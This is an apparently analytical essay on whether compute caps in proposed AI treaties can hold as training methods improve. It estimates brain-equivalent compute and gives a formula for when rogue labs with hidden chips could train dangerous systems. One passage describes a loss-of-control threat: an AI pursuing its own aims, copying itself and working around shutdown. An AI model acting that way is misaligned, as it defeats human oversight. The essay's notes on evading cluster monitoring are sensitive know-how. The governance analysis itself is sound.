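DeepSeek-V3 shows what a lab can do with a moderate shortage of chips. Under American export controls, its developers trained it with 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on the more powerful H100. But the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale, and its final training run was still above the MIRI threshold.

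### When the supply of chips stops growing

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn the dependence of research on compute into a model. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and E the compute spent on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When experimental compute E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency A settles at λ/β times that rate. If the growth rate of experimental compute halves, the growth rate of efficiency eventually halves too.

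With E held constant, the model predicts that efficiency keeps improving, but more slowly each year. For example, if efficiency is improving at 3.5× a year when the cap arrives and β is 1, it improves about 2.3× in the first year and 1.2× in the fifth, and is about 13 times higher after ten years. At the original rate, the ten-year gain would have been nearly 280,000×. With a β of 0.5, the ten-year gain is about 50×. No one knows the right value of β, but for any positive value the rate of improvement falls over time.

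The model assumes that research is limited mainly by compute rather than by skilled labour, an assumption the paper calls contestable. The historical record is not enough to test it, because compute and efficiency both grew steadily over the same years, with no long period in which only one of them grew.

Whether efficiency keeps improving also depends on what a settlement caps. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. A cap on the size of a single run would leave most of those experiments legal. To hold E constant, a settlement must limit how many chips researchers can use in total, or what they may do with them.

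If a settlement holds research compute constant, the compute needed can reasonably be expected to fall by 1.5× to 3× a year in the first years, and more slowly later. The lower end matches the small-scale results for pre-training. The upper end allows for the GPT-2 evidence and some gains from post-training. Under Plan A, compute keeps growing, so the case for expecting a slower rate depends on how well governments restrain research.

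### AI systems as researchers

Automation could upset all of these estimates, because AI systems might do the work of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask when better methods would lead to better AI, which would find still better methods, fast enough for progress to accelerate without more chips or people. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- the return to research, meaning how much efficiency grows for each 1% of extra research effort
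- how much research effort grows when AI systems become more capable
- how much capability grows when methods become more efficient

By one estimate, the condition holds if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of capabilities makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest a figure of around 9% since coding agents appeared, so the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. The estimate is very rough, and the 9% figure has been rising.

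Even a loop below the threshold can raise the ten-year gain under a cap, from about 13× to about 90× if the loop is at 60% strength and the other assumptions in the first illustration are unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of training where success is easy to check and then stalls on the rest. For instance, software that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double its speed.

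AI systems get mixed results on research tasks. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems. One study they cite found that AI-generated research ideas rated highly against human ones, while another found weaknesses both in choosing what to pursue and in carrying it out. These results are hard to compare, and benchmark questions differ from the real problems of training a model. The results are consistent with AI speeding up research, mostly where success is easy to check, but not yet replacing researchers.

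How much AI speeds up a small actor's research depends on the settlement. If the MIRI ban works, no lawful developer trains a model that is better at AI research, so a hidden lab gets a one-time boost from existing models. It must also split its few chips between running those models and running the experiments they propose. Under Plan A, expert-level AI would be running on large clusters by the mid-2030s, and governments would have to stop it from improving training methods. If it did improve them and companies published the results, small labs would benefit from research they could not have done themselves.

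### Restricting research or publishing it

Scher and colleagues would restrict research because they see three dangers in letting it continue. First, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 3× a year, so inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. Monitoring those might be impossible, and they think it would be wrong in any case. Second, efficiency might jump suddenly, with little warning. They estimate that the Transformer gave a 7.2× gain, or about two years of ordinary progress. Third, they fear that a new kind of learning algorithm might need far less compute.

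*The Closing Window* (2026) also warns that, because of the steady fall, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold for monitored clusters while more and more unmonitored clusters became powerful enough for a dangerous run.

Forethought answers that a hard cap on training would remove much of the danger from the steady fall. If past gains came mostly from scale-dependent methods, the 3× rate overstates the gains at a fixed run size, and a research ban is less necessary. This is a good reply to the steady fall but a weaker one to the sudden jump, because the Transformer gave a gain of about 28× even at 10^17 FLOP, and its inventors needed very little compute to find it. The evidence therefore supports a research restriction mainly as protection against rare discoveries.

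It is less clear how well a ban would work against a hidden lab. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblower programmes. Inspectors would also treat an unapproved method in a monitored run as evidence of illegal research. A lab that trains in secret would avoid that check, but it would still lose everyone else's published work, which is probably worth more to it than anything its own staff could find. A serious drawback is that the ban would mostly restrict people with no intention of building anything dangerous, and Scher and colleagues themselves call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

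Plan A instead makes companies publish their methods. Companies gain less from discoveries they must share, so they have less reason to look for them. Publication also lets the United States and China see that neither holds a secret advantage, and lets outsiders judge whether a method is safe.

Critics object that publication helps covert projects as much as honest ones, and that nobody can withdraw a method once it is public. Someone could use it to push older open-weight models past the capability ceiling. A company also profits from being first, even for a few months, so the incentive to look for new methods may not fall by much. Some critics doubt that regulators could keep up, because a company might publish a vague account of a new technique, rivals might copy it, and everyone would be using it by the time an agency saw the danger. One critic guessed that rules of this kind would slow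 research by no more than a factor of two.

Supporters of publication reply that secrecy is also dangerous. If only the two governments knew a very efficient method, each could run a powerful system without the other knowing, and the resulting suspicion might end the deal. Restricting what researchers may say would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The plan relies mainly on regulators to slow progress, though it also uses publication.

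Plan A would also raise the largest training runs from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035, and Forethought thinks this would undermine the slowdown in methods. As runs grow, the advantage of a scale-dependent method becomes too large to miss. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built version would have beaten the LSTM by perhaps 100×. Larger runs may also reveal improvements that do not show up at today's scale. For this reason, some participants in the debate would limit chips and let research continue.

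Small actors would gain less from Plan A's publications than a state's covert project would. A method that companies discover at 10^30 FLOP may offer little at the 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP that a small lab can manage. The exceptions are methods that work best on small runs. Forethought cites one study in which filtering the training data helped at low compute but not at high compute. Frontier developers have had little reason to look for such methods, but Barnett notes that researchers might turn to them under a hard cap. Their discoveries would suit a hidden lab better than methods developed for large runs.

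## How little compute a dangerous system might need

As methods improve, it takes less compute to reach a given capability. A cap on research compute would slow this trend, but it would continue until methods reached some limit. A settlement that has to last for decades depends on where that limit lies. Someone with 16 chips, the MIRI limit, can do about 5×10^23 FLOP in a year, and a lab with a thousand chips can do about 3×10^25. If training a dangerous system always took at least 10^28 FLOP, inspectors could ignore both.

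*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, assumes that algorithms can become at most 100,000 times as efficient as they were in 2025. At that limit, a training run that took 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would take 10^21, which 16 H100s could do in under a day. But the same paper cites a 2023 estimate by Tom Davidson that training human-level AI, meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can, would take around 10^36 FLOP. A gain of 100,000× would reduce that only to 10^31, which would take the 27 million H100e of an open national programme about twelve years. The starting estimate therefore matters as much as the limit, and the human brain is the only working example of general intelligence on which to base it.

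### The brain as a yardstick

The usual estimate of the brain's computing speed comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts to find out what speed would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a brain can.

Carlsmith's most trusted method was to count signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 connections between neurons, called synapses, and he estimated that each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal's effect on the receiving neuron, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second. He thought that learning and the other ways cells communicate would probably fit within the same range. He judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP a second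 is enough to match the brain, and put the chance that a computer needs more than 10^21 at under 10%.

One H100 does about 10^15 FLOP a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at that speed would do

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

between birth and the age of 30. This is exactly the MIRI threshold for banning a training run. The match is probably an accident, since Scher and colleagues chose a figure slightly below the size of existing near-frontier models. The table repeats the sum for Carlsmith's other figures, using the same chip speeds as before.

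| Brain's speed (FLOP a second) | FLOP in 30 years | Time on 16 H100e | Time on 1,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 1 week | 3 hours |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 2 years | 12 days |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 200 years | 3 years |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 2 million years | 30,000 years |

At the central estimate of the brain's computing speed, a small lab could do a human lifetime's worth of computing in under two weeks. At 10^17 FLOP/s, it would need either a few years or more chips, and at 10^21 FLOP/s, no small actor could come close.

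Nobody has narrowed the range much since. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that brains do not do arithmetic on decimal numbers, and that the timing of signals, the chemistry around a neuron and chance may all affect what it computes, but it still adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP a second. As a cross-check, Carlsmith scaled up from neural networks that predict how the retina responds to images and got 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP a second, which he took as weak evidence that his main range was too low.

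### What the comparison leaves out

Carlsmith compared estimating the brain's computation to counting the bricks in an old bridge. A builder could learn from the count how many bricks are enough, but not how to build the bridge, and a better design might use fewer. The brain learns adult human abilities using perhaps 10^24 FLOP, but engineers don't know how it does so.

Evolution selected the brain's inherited layout over hundreds of millions of years. Some researchers think this amounts to training over millions of lifetimes, which engineers would have to make up for. Steven Byrnes rejects this view in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He thinks the inherited part consists mostly of settings and network structure that a small team could find by trial and error. If he is wrong, most of the extra compute would go to research, and the final training run might still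 be small. A rogue lab that obtained the finished method would not have to repeat the research.

The brain also learns from little data. If the best balance between compute and data is the same for brains as for AI systems, a brain would learn most efficiently from about 10,000 times more data than a lifetime supplies, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). A smaller network trained on far more data might then reach the same ability with less compute, although a lab that generated the data in simulation would also need compute to run the simulation.

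Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) adds that people spend little of their lives on focused study, and that evolution had to work within biological constraints. It estimates that training could become between 10,000 and 10 billion times more efficient than human learning. Taken literally, that puts the minimum training compute between 10^14 and 10^20 FLOP. The lower figure, which an H100 could perform in a tenth of a second, is hard to believe, and Forethought presents the whole note as rough. But even if training were only ten times more efficient than human learning, 16 H100s could complete it in about ten weeks.

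Memory could raise the requirement. Carlsmith counted only arithmetic, and a chip that has to wait for data does less arithmetic than its specifications suggest. Byrnes argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold less than about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12 gigabytes, which would fit on a gaming graphics card. A commenter on his later work replied that brains are much better at moving information than at arithmetic, and that matching one would take about 5,000 graphics processors. That number came unchecked from a chatbot and deserves little weight, but it is reasonable to object that FLOP alone may understate the hardware a brain-like system needs.

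A system that matches one adult is not necessarily dangerous. If it needs 10^15 FLOP a second, each H100 would run one copy at human speed. Sixteen chips would then match a small research team working around the clock, and a thousand would match a mid-sized company. To threaten the world, the system would have to become much more capable than the people it was modelled on, or spread to other people's chips.

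### The case for a small superintelligence

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, eventually will. He thinks a system using such an algorithm would quickly become much more capable. His evidence that the algorithm exists is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units of broadly similar design. Byrnes believes they all run one general learning method. The instructions for building the cortex fit in a fairly small genome. People with essentially the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for.

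He guesses that engineers who understood this method could train a human-level system from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, so the run would take about 2×10^22. In practice he expects researchers to use perhaps ten H100s for a couple of weeks, which comes to 1.2×10^22 FLOP, roughly the same amount. Such a run would be close to the level where supervision begins under the MIRI draft, and it would use fewer chips than the draft allows outside monitored sites.

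Byrnes gets below 10^24 by lowering Carlsmith's figures. In his 2023 essay he allows about 1 FLOP for each signal between neurons, then takes off a further factor of perhaps 100 because running the brain's algorithm directly should take much less compute than simulating the neurons that run it. He compares this with emulating the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to emulate it perfectly on a 3-gigahertz computer, while imperfect but playable emulators had run at 25 megahertz. The comparison makes a saving plausible but doesn't show how large it is, and Byrnes admits he offers no justification for the factor of 100. At the time, 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3×10^17 FLOP a second for running human-level AI, about 3,000 times his.

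Byrnes's more unusual claim is that a brain-like system would need little further research to become superintelligent. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human writing, which he thinks limits them to roughly existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to learn for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with chess and Go. Once it reached human level, he expects that more training, more neurons, higher speed and many copies would take it well beyond. He estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two years of calendar time. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the same step takes millions of person-years.

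He estimates that tens of thousands of people or groups around the world could then train a superintelligence. Watching the large data centres would help only a little. He also thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate people who experiment with small models that the idea is not worth discussing, although the MIRI draft would regulate them. He expects the new method to arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says nobody really knows.

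### Why scale might still matter

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the fullest reply. Greenblatt argues that before anyone has the complete method, somebody will have a worse version, perhaps 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. People with large clusters will make that version useful first, possibly by combining it with language models. Greenblatt expects them to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

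Greenblatt also doubts that the step from human to superhuman is small. AlphaZero's skill at Go improved by roughly two to four standard deviations among human players for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, going from a skilled player to one far beyond the world champion would take 30 to 300 times more compute. Starting from Byrnes's 2×10^22 FLOP, the total would be 6×10^23 to 6×10^24 FLOP, which a lab with a thousand chips could perform in one to ten weeks. But Greenblatt expects a slower rate in practice, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held throughout, the same step would take about 40,000 times more compute, or nearly 10^27 FLOP, and the lab would need more than twenty years. Small actors' prospects depend heavily on this rate, and the evidence for it comes mostly from board games.

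Other commenters discussed whether the method would arrive gradually. One argued that evolution improves things in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful by itself, and engineers should get partial results along the way. Another answered that an engineer who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Byrnes argues that partial versions won't attract attention, because language models will already do everything those versions can do.

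It is also unclear why nobody has found the method yet. Several alternatives to the Transformer have matched it without clearly beating it, and one commenter took this to mean that most gains come from scale. Someone replied under *Foom & Doom 1* that these designs may share a weakness because they all belong to the same general approach. Another participant argued for patience because experiments with a human lifetime's worth of compute have only recently become cheap. In 2025 a run of 3×10^23 FLOP cost roughly $200,000, and that commenter expected it to cost about $30,000 five years later.

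Byrnes compared the missing algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have failed to prove or disprove for generations despite a million-dollar prize. He meant that a solution can look simple in hindsight and still take a long time to find. He expects language models to be no more than useful tools in the search. If they do find the algorithm themselves, the companies and governments with the most chips will probably have it first, and small actors would get it through publication or theft.

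The example of the human brain makes Byrnes's claim about compute believable as a long-run limit. His claim that the change will come suddenly, and to a small group, rests mostly on his own intuitions about how brains work, as several readers complained. How suddenly it comes also depends on the settlement. Under Plan A, a clumsy early version would probably appear on a large, inspected cluster, giving regulators some warning. Under the MIRI ban, nobody could lawfully build that early version, so the discovery might take longer but be nearly complete when it came to light.

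### Sudden gains and steady ones

A sudden gain is more disruptive when ordinary progress is slow. The 7.2× gain that the MIRI draft credits to the Transformer equals about two years of progress at 3× a year, but only about one year at 5× to 10×, which is probably the recent rate of catch-up progress. Under a settlement that had slowed progress to 1.5× a year, it would equal almost five years. A 1,000× gain, which Byrnes expects relative to GPT-4, would equal more than six years of progress at 3× a year and about 17 years at 1.5×.

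Inspectors can plan for a steady fall in the compute needed by lowering thresholds on a schedule. They can't do this for a sudden drop, and they may not learn of the advance behind it until somebody has used it. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would fail if a method outside deep learning succeeded. They suggest extending the research restrictions to any such method that looks likely to lead to superintelligence, which would require officials to recognise it while it was still obscure.

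Past cases are a poor guide to how likely a jump is. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake, and his counterexamples include wheels on suitcases. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* he argues that researchers who adopt a new approach usually get close to its best efficiency quickly. He considers the modest gains since the Transformer weak evidence that the same would happen with a new method.

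Some changes fall between a steady trend and a new method. *The Closing Window* puts reasoning models in this category, since extra inference could make a model dangerous even if it was trained below the threshold. But if that inference takes a great deal of compute, only large clusters could run it, and inspectors would already be watching those.

### What small models can already do

Some harms need very little compute today. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri of RAND, an American research organisation, studied models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. He collected test results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given average score had shrunk about tenfold in a year. He also estimated the compute AI would need to repeat past cases of online disinformation, email fraud, voice cloning and faked images. Consumer hardware was enough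 for nearly all of them. Ten V100s, a data-centre chip several generations old, exceeded even his highest estimates and would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

Puri did not run the campaigns, and he acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models this small would succeed at them. The studies he cites make success plausible for some of the campaigns. In one study, a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. He also found that ordinary work such as transcribing calls or predicting protein structures takes more computing than the harmful campaigns would, so a government could not block the campaigns by lowering a compute threshold without also stopping much legitimate work.

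These are narrow harms. A person chooses the target, the model produces text, sound or images, and the damage is limited by how many people the attacker can reach. Puri also measured the hardware needed to run finished models, and small models are often distilled from much larger ones. So a tenfold reduction in model size does not mean that a rogue lab could train a comparable model from scratch with a tenth of the compute.

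Losing control of an AI system is a different danger. The system would have to pursue aims of its own, find computers to run on, copy itself and work around attempts to shut it down, all well enough that people could not stop it. *The Closing Window* points out that a system that could spread by itself might still be harmless if it could do little else. None of Puri's campaigns requires these abilities, so their low cost is almost no evidence of how much compute it would take to train a system that had them.

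Running such a system would probably be much easier than training it. The parameters of the largest open models take up around one terabyte, slightly less than the combined memory of 16 H100s, so a system of similar size could run on a cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. A government also could not prove to others that it had deleted every copy, because ordinary training leaves copies on many different chips. A limit on compute could stop a rogue lab from training the system, but it would do little to stop the lab from running it afterward.

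## How long a compute limit holds

A compute limit works as long as a rogue cannot secretly use as much compute as a dangerous training run needs. Better methods keep lowering the amount needed, so the limit eventually fails against any given rogue. A short formula gives a rough date for that failure.

Let C be the FLOP needed to train a dangerous system on the day the settlement starts, U the FLOP that a rogue can put into one training run, and g the factor by which the requirement falls each year. After t years the requirement is C/g^t. The limit fails when this figure has fallen to U, which happens after

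T = ln(C/U) / ln(g)

years. If U is larger than C to begin with, the limit never works at all.

### Four rogues and three rates

Nobody knows C. The table below assumes 10^27 FLOP, somewhat more than the largest runs of 2025 used, and a rogue actor that runs its chips at half their peak speed for one year. At 989 trillion operations a second, the speed Scher and colleagues use to define an H100e, 16 chips would perform about 2.5×10^23 FLOP. The earlier comparison of rogue actors by cost gave twice as much because it counted 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic assumed here. At 3× a year, the difference changes T by less than eight months.

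The lowest rate, 1.9× a year, is Forethought's estimate of past progress if training runs had stayed small. The middle rate, 3×, appears in the MIRI draft and is the fastest progress to expect if a settlement holds research compute constant. The highest rate, 20×, is MIRI's best guess for catch-up progress. The most likely recent rate, 5× to 10×, falls between the last two columns.

| Rogue's chips | FLOP in a year | T at 1.9× a year | T at 3× a year | T at 20× a year |
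|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e ($500,000) | 2.5×10^23 | 13 years | 7.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 1,000 H100e ($31 million) | 1.6×10^25 | 6.5 years | 3.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 10,000 H100e ($300 million) | 1.6×10^26 | 2.9 years | 1.7 years | 0.6 years |
| 500,000 H100e (hidden stock) | 7.8×10^27 | none | none | none |

The owner of 16 chips starts 4,000 times short of the requirement, and only better methods can close a gap that large. How long the limit holds against this owner therefore varies by ten years, depending on how fast methods improve. The owner of 500,000 chips could finish the run in 47 days on the day the settlement began, and no restriction on research would change that. Any hidden stock above about 64,000 H100e could finish the run within a year.

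Stocks of that size are beyond any small actor, but a state could hide one and lend it to a lab or lose control of it to a faction. Smugglers have probably already brought more than 500,000 H100e into China. The chips could be spread across many sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together. A hundred such sites would hold the whole stock. The chips would be easier to notice in a single building, which would have a third of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, listed by Epoch AI as the largest known AI data centre.

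Slowing research delays owners of tiny clusters the most, while tracking chips matters most for large hidden stocks. Slowing progress from 3× to 1.9× a year delays the owner of 16 chips by more than five years, but the owner of 10,000 by only 14 months. Finding all but 1,000 of 500,000 hidden chips adds six and a half years of delay if progress is 1.9× a year, but only 17 months if it is 20×, so tracking chips helps much less if nothing restrains research.

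The assumption of a one-year run matters little. A rogue who starts later has better methods but less time to use its chips. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, the run that finishes earliest lasts 1/ln(g) years, which is about 19 months at 1.9× a year, 11 months at 3× and four months at 20×. At any of these rates, it would finish less than four months sooner than a one-year run. T is when a rogue could start a sufficient one-year run, so the dangerous system would appear up to a year after T.

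### If the requirement is higher or lower

A tenfold change in C moves T by the same amount for every rogue still short of the requirement. T moves by 3.6 years at 1.9× a year, 2.1 years at 3× and nine months at 20×.

| C (FLOP) | 16 H100e, 1.9× | 16 H100e, 3× | 10,000 H100e, 1.9× | 10,000 H100e, 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2.2 years | 1.3 years | none | none |
| 10^26 | 9.3 years | 5.5 years | none | none |
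| 10^27 | 13 years | 7.5 years | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 10^28 | 17 years | 9.6 years | 6.5 years | 3.8 years |
| 10^30 | 24 years | 14 years | 14 years | 8 years |

The first row uses the central estimate of the computing a human brain does over 30 years. If a method that efficient existed when the settlement began, a lab with a thousand chips could use it at once. If Byrnes's guess of about 2×10^22 FLOP for a brain-like system is right, even someone with 16 chips would have enough compute from the first day. C is more uncertain than g, and measuring today's models can't narrow that uncertainty much.

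C also depends on when the settlement starts. Until then, the compute needed for any capability that somebody has already reached keeps falling at the uncapped rate. If that rate is 10× a year, two years of delay lower C a hundredfold. If the requirement then falls at 1.9× a year, the delay shortens protection by about seven years. Scher and colleagues expect a model trained at their own threshold of 10^24 FLOP to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect.

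### Why the dates are rough

Methods improve unevenly, though the formula assumes a steady rate. In a study of how AI capabilities spread, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) note that efficiency gains usually arrive as separate innovations, and give three examples from image recognition. If efficiency otherwise improved by a factor of 1.9 a year, a single 1,000-fold jump would cut T for the owner of 16 chips from 13 years to about two.

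Efficiency gains might also slow down. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, efficiency improves a little less each year once research compute stops growing, and the paper gives two illustrative settings for how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the rate starts at 3.5× a year, the owner of 16 chips would wait a century or much longer under these settings for the 4,000-fold gain they need. The owner of 10,000 chips needs only a 6.4-fold gain, which would take 2.5 to 4.5 years. A slowdown therefore protects well against tiny clusters but barely against large ones.

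Training efficiency may also have a ceiling. If methods can improve at most 100,000-fold, the limit used in the economic model GATE, 16 chips would never be enough for any C above 2.5×10^28, and the last row would read "never" instead of 24 years. Other estimates of the ceiling are far higher.

Past rates are also hard to extrapolate over many years. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that progress of 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, though the two designs do not look very different. Ho thinks better data and gains that grow with scale explain part of the gap, but is not sure they explain all of it. Under the MIRI ban, a rogue would also have no leader to catch up with, so T could be much longer than in the table.

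The formula leaves out memory, which also constrains small clusters. The parameters of the largest open models nearly fill the memory of 16 H100s. Training also has to store intermediate results, so a model of that size would not fit on those chips without slow workarounds. A rogue developer could get around this by linking several small sites. If the techniques for linking sites improve, *The Closing Window* suggests first capping memory, then lowering the limit on cluster size or having internet providers help spot suspicious traffic.

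The formula also assumes that the first attempt works. A rogue that spent nine tenths of its compute on experiments, as OpenAI probably did in 2024, would have a tenth of U left for the final training run. The limit would then hold 3.6 years longer at 1.9× a year, or 2.1 years longer at 3×. A rogue that followed a published recipe would use less compute on experiments. Either way, it would need both the chips and people skilled at running a large cluster.

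### What newer chips add

So far we have assumed that the rogue's chips stay the same. A rogue who can keep buying chips gets more compute each year for the same money, because chips improve faster than their prices rise. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s, a growth rate of 1.3× a year.

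Performance per dollar has risen faster lately. In data on chip sales from 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures make the market look slightly better than it is for an outside buyer, because Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturers. For projections over a decade, 1.3× a year is safer. Part of the earlier gain came from doing arithmetic on shorter numbers, and developers have little room to shorten them further, having already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

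If performance per dollar grows by a factor h each year, a rogue with a fixed budget closes the gap faster:

T = ln(C/U) / (ln(g) + ln(h))

With h at 1.3, the $500,000 rogue's time falls from 13 years to about 9 at 1.9×, from 7.5 years to 6 at 3×, and from 2.8 years to 2.5 at 20×, so hardware matters most when research is slow.

A rogue developer can benefit from cheaper computing power only by buying new chips, which would be tracked from the factory. After nine years, $500,000 would buy about 180 H100e, eleven times what the MIRI draft allows outside monitored sites. An owner who stayed within the draft's limit would gain no speed by upgrading, because the limit is on total performance, not the number of chips. Lower prices don't help anyone relying on chips hidden before the settlement, and those chips age. Scher and colleagues describe the lifecycle of AI chips as typically only a few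 years. The draft restricts research on better chips partly because a site with more efficient chips would use less electricity and so be easier to hide.

### More actors each year

The formula treats one rogue at a time, but a falling requirement also increases the number of people who could be one. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call this the access effect. They describe training as two conversions. Money i buys compute at a rate set by the hardware, and compute produces performance p at a rate set by the algorithms, so

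p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h stands for the hardware and f_a for the algorithms. Both functions improve over time, so a given performance costs less each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is a fall of nearly 4× a year with hardware and software together.

They illustrate the consequence with three kinds of developer: one that spends heavily to lead the field, one with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. At first nobody can train a model with a certain capability. As efficiency improves, the leader becomes able to train one, then the moderate spender, and finally the individual or small group. Efficiency also lets the leader achieve more with the same money, which matters for defence.

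The example assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone has the same methods, and that nobody can use a model somebody else trained. The paper later relaxes all three assumptions. Plan A comes close to the second assumption because its methods are published. Under the MIRI treaty, there would be little to publish, and knowledge would spread mainly through leaks and people changing jobs.

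The delay between two developers is ln(U₁/U₂)/ln(g). Between the owner of 10,000 chips and the owner of 16, the delay is ten years if g is 1.9× a year, just under six at 3× and about two at 20×. It doesn't depend on C. If inspectors caught a 10,000-chip project that had just become able to train a dangerous system, they could roughly estimate how long they had before a group with $500,000 could do the same, barring a sudden advance.

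Pilz and colleagues think a pause by leading developers works only while few actors have the capability in question. In a long pause, the access effect keeps adding such actors, so governments would need global coordination and strict oversight of compute. Even then, they warn, full control may not be possible. Ho argues that if others can easily copy better methods, then shortly after leading models can help novices make biological weapons, novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves. In the calculation above, the delay for someone with 16 chips is about three years at the fastest rate and 13 at the slowest.

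### A shrinking limit

Governments could tighten the rules as methods improve. Scher and colleagues reason that the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor has to shrink as fast as the compute requirement to give the same assurance about what unmonitored chips can produce. If the requirement falls 3× a year, a limit of 16 H100e would have to drop to about five after one year and two after two years, and it would fall below a single H100 in two and a half years. At 1.9× a year, it would fall below a single H100 in a little over four years.

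This is much shorter than the 7.5 years in the table because the two calculations treat the safety margin differently. The formula lets the margin run out. If C is 10^27, a cluster of 16 chips starts with 1/4,000 of the compute it needs, and the rules can stay the same until it has enough. Scher and colleagues instead keep the margin at its original size, because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. That caution makes sense when C could be 10^24 or 10^28, but it has serious drawbacks. Small clusters are already the hardest to find, and each reduction in the limit would bring more people with no dangerous intentions under the rules.

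The training thresholds would have to fall too. If they fell by a factor of three each year, a ban at 10^24 FLOP would become a ban at about 4×10^22 FLOP after three years. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most advanced models, describes reasons to move a threshold in either direction. Cheaper computing brings more developers over a fixed threshold each year, which is a reason to raise it and keep regulators' workload manageable. But better algorithms allow developers to train dangerous models below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it.

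The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body immediately change the compute thresholds, or the size of cluster that needs monitoring, if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The technical body would learn about progress partly by testing models from supervised runs. Because those runs may use only approved methods, the tests would give little warning of a technique that a rogue developer had kept secret.

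Lower training thresholds also bind only the people who obey them. A hidden lab is limited by the chips it can get, and *The Closing Window* concludes that controls on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. With C at 10^27, one H100 running for a year would be enough after 17 years if methods improve 1.9× a year, after ten years at 3×, and after less than four at 20×. A consumer card is slower, so it would take somewhat longer to reach that point. For a halt to last decades, progress in methods would have to slow well below 1.9× a year, or C would have to be far higher than 10^27.

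## Tracking the chips

How many chips a rogue actor can gather depends on how closely governments and sellers track each chip from the factory to the end of its working life. Most of the practical experience comes from American export controls, which have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These controls are only a partial test, because export officials mainly want to know which country a chip is in. To guard against small actors, officials enforcing a settlement would also need to know which building each chip is in and who is using it, in the United States as much as in China.

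### From the factory to the buyer

Chips are easiest to count at the factory, because few factories can make them. The manufacturer knows how many wafers it processed, and the designer knows how many working chips it received. Companies that wanted more certainty used to send employees to watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. That was expensive and open to abuse, and it is hard to do for millions of chips.

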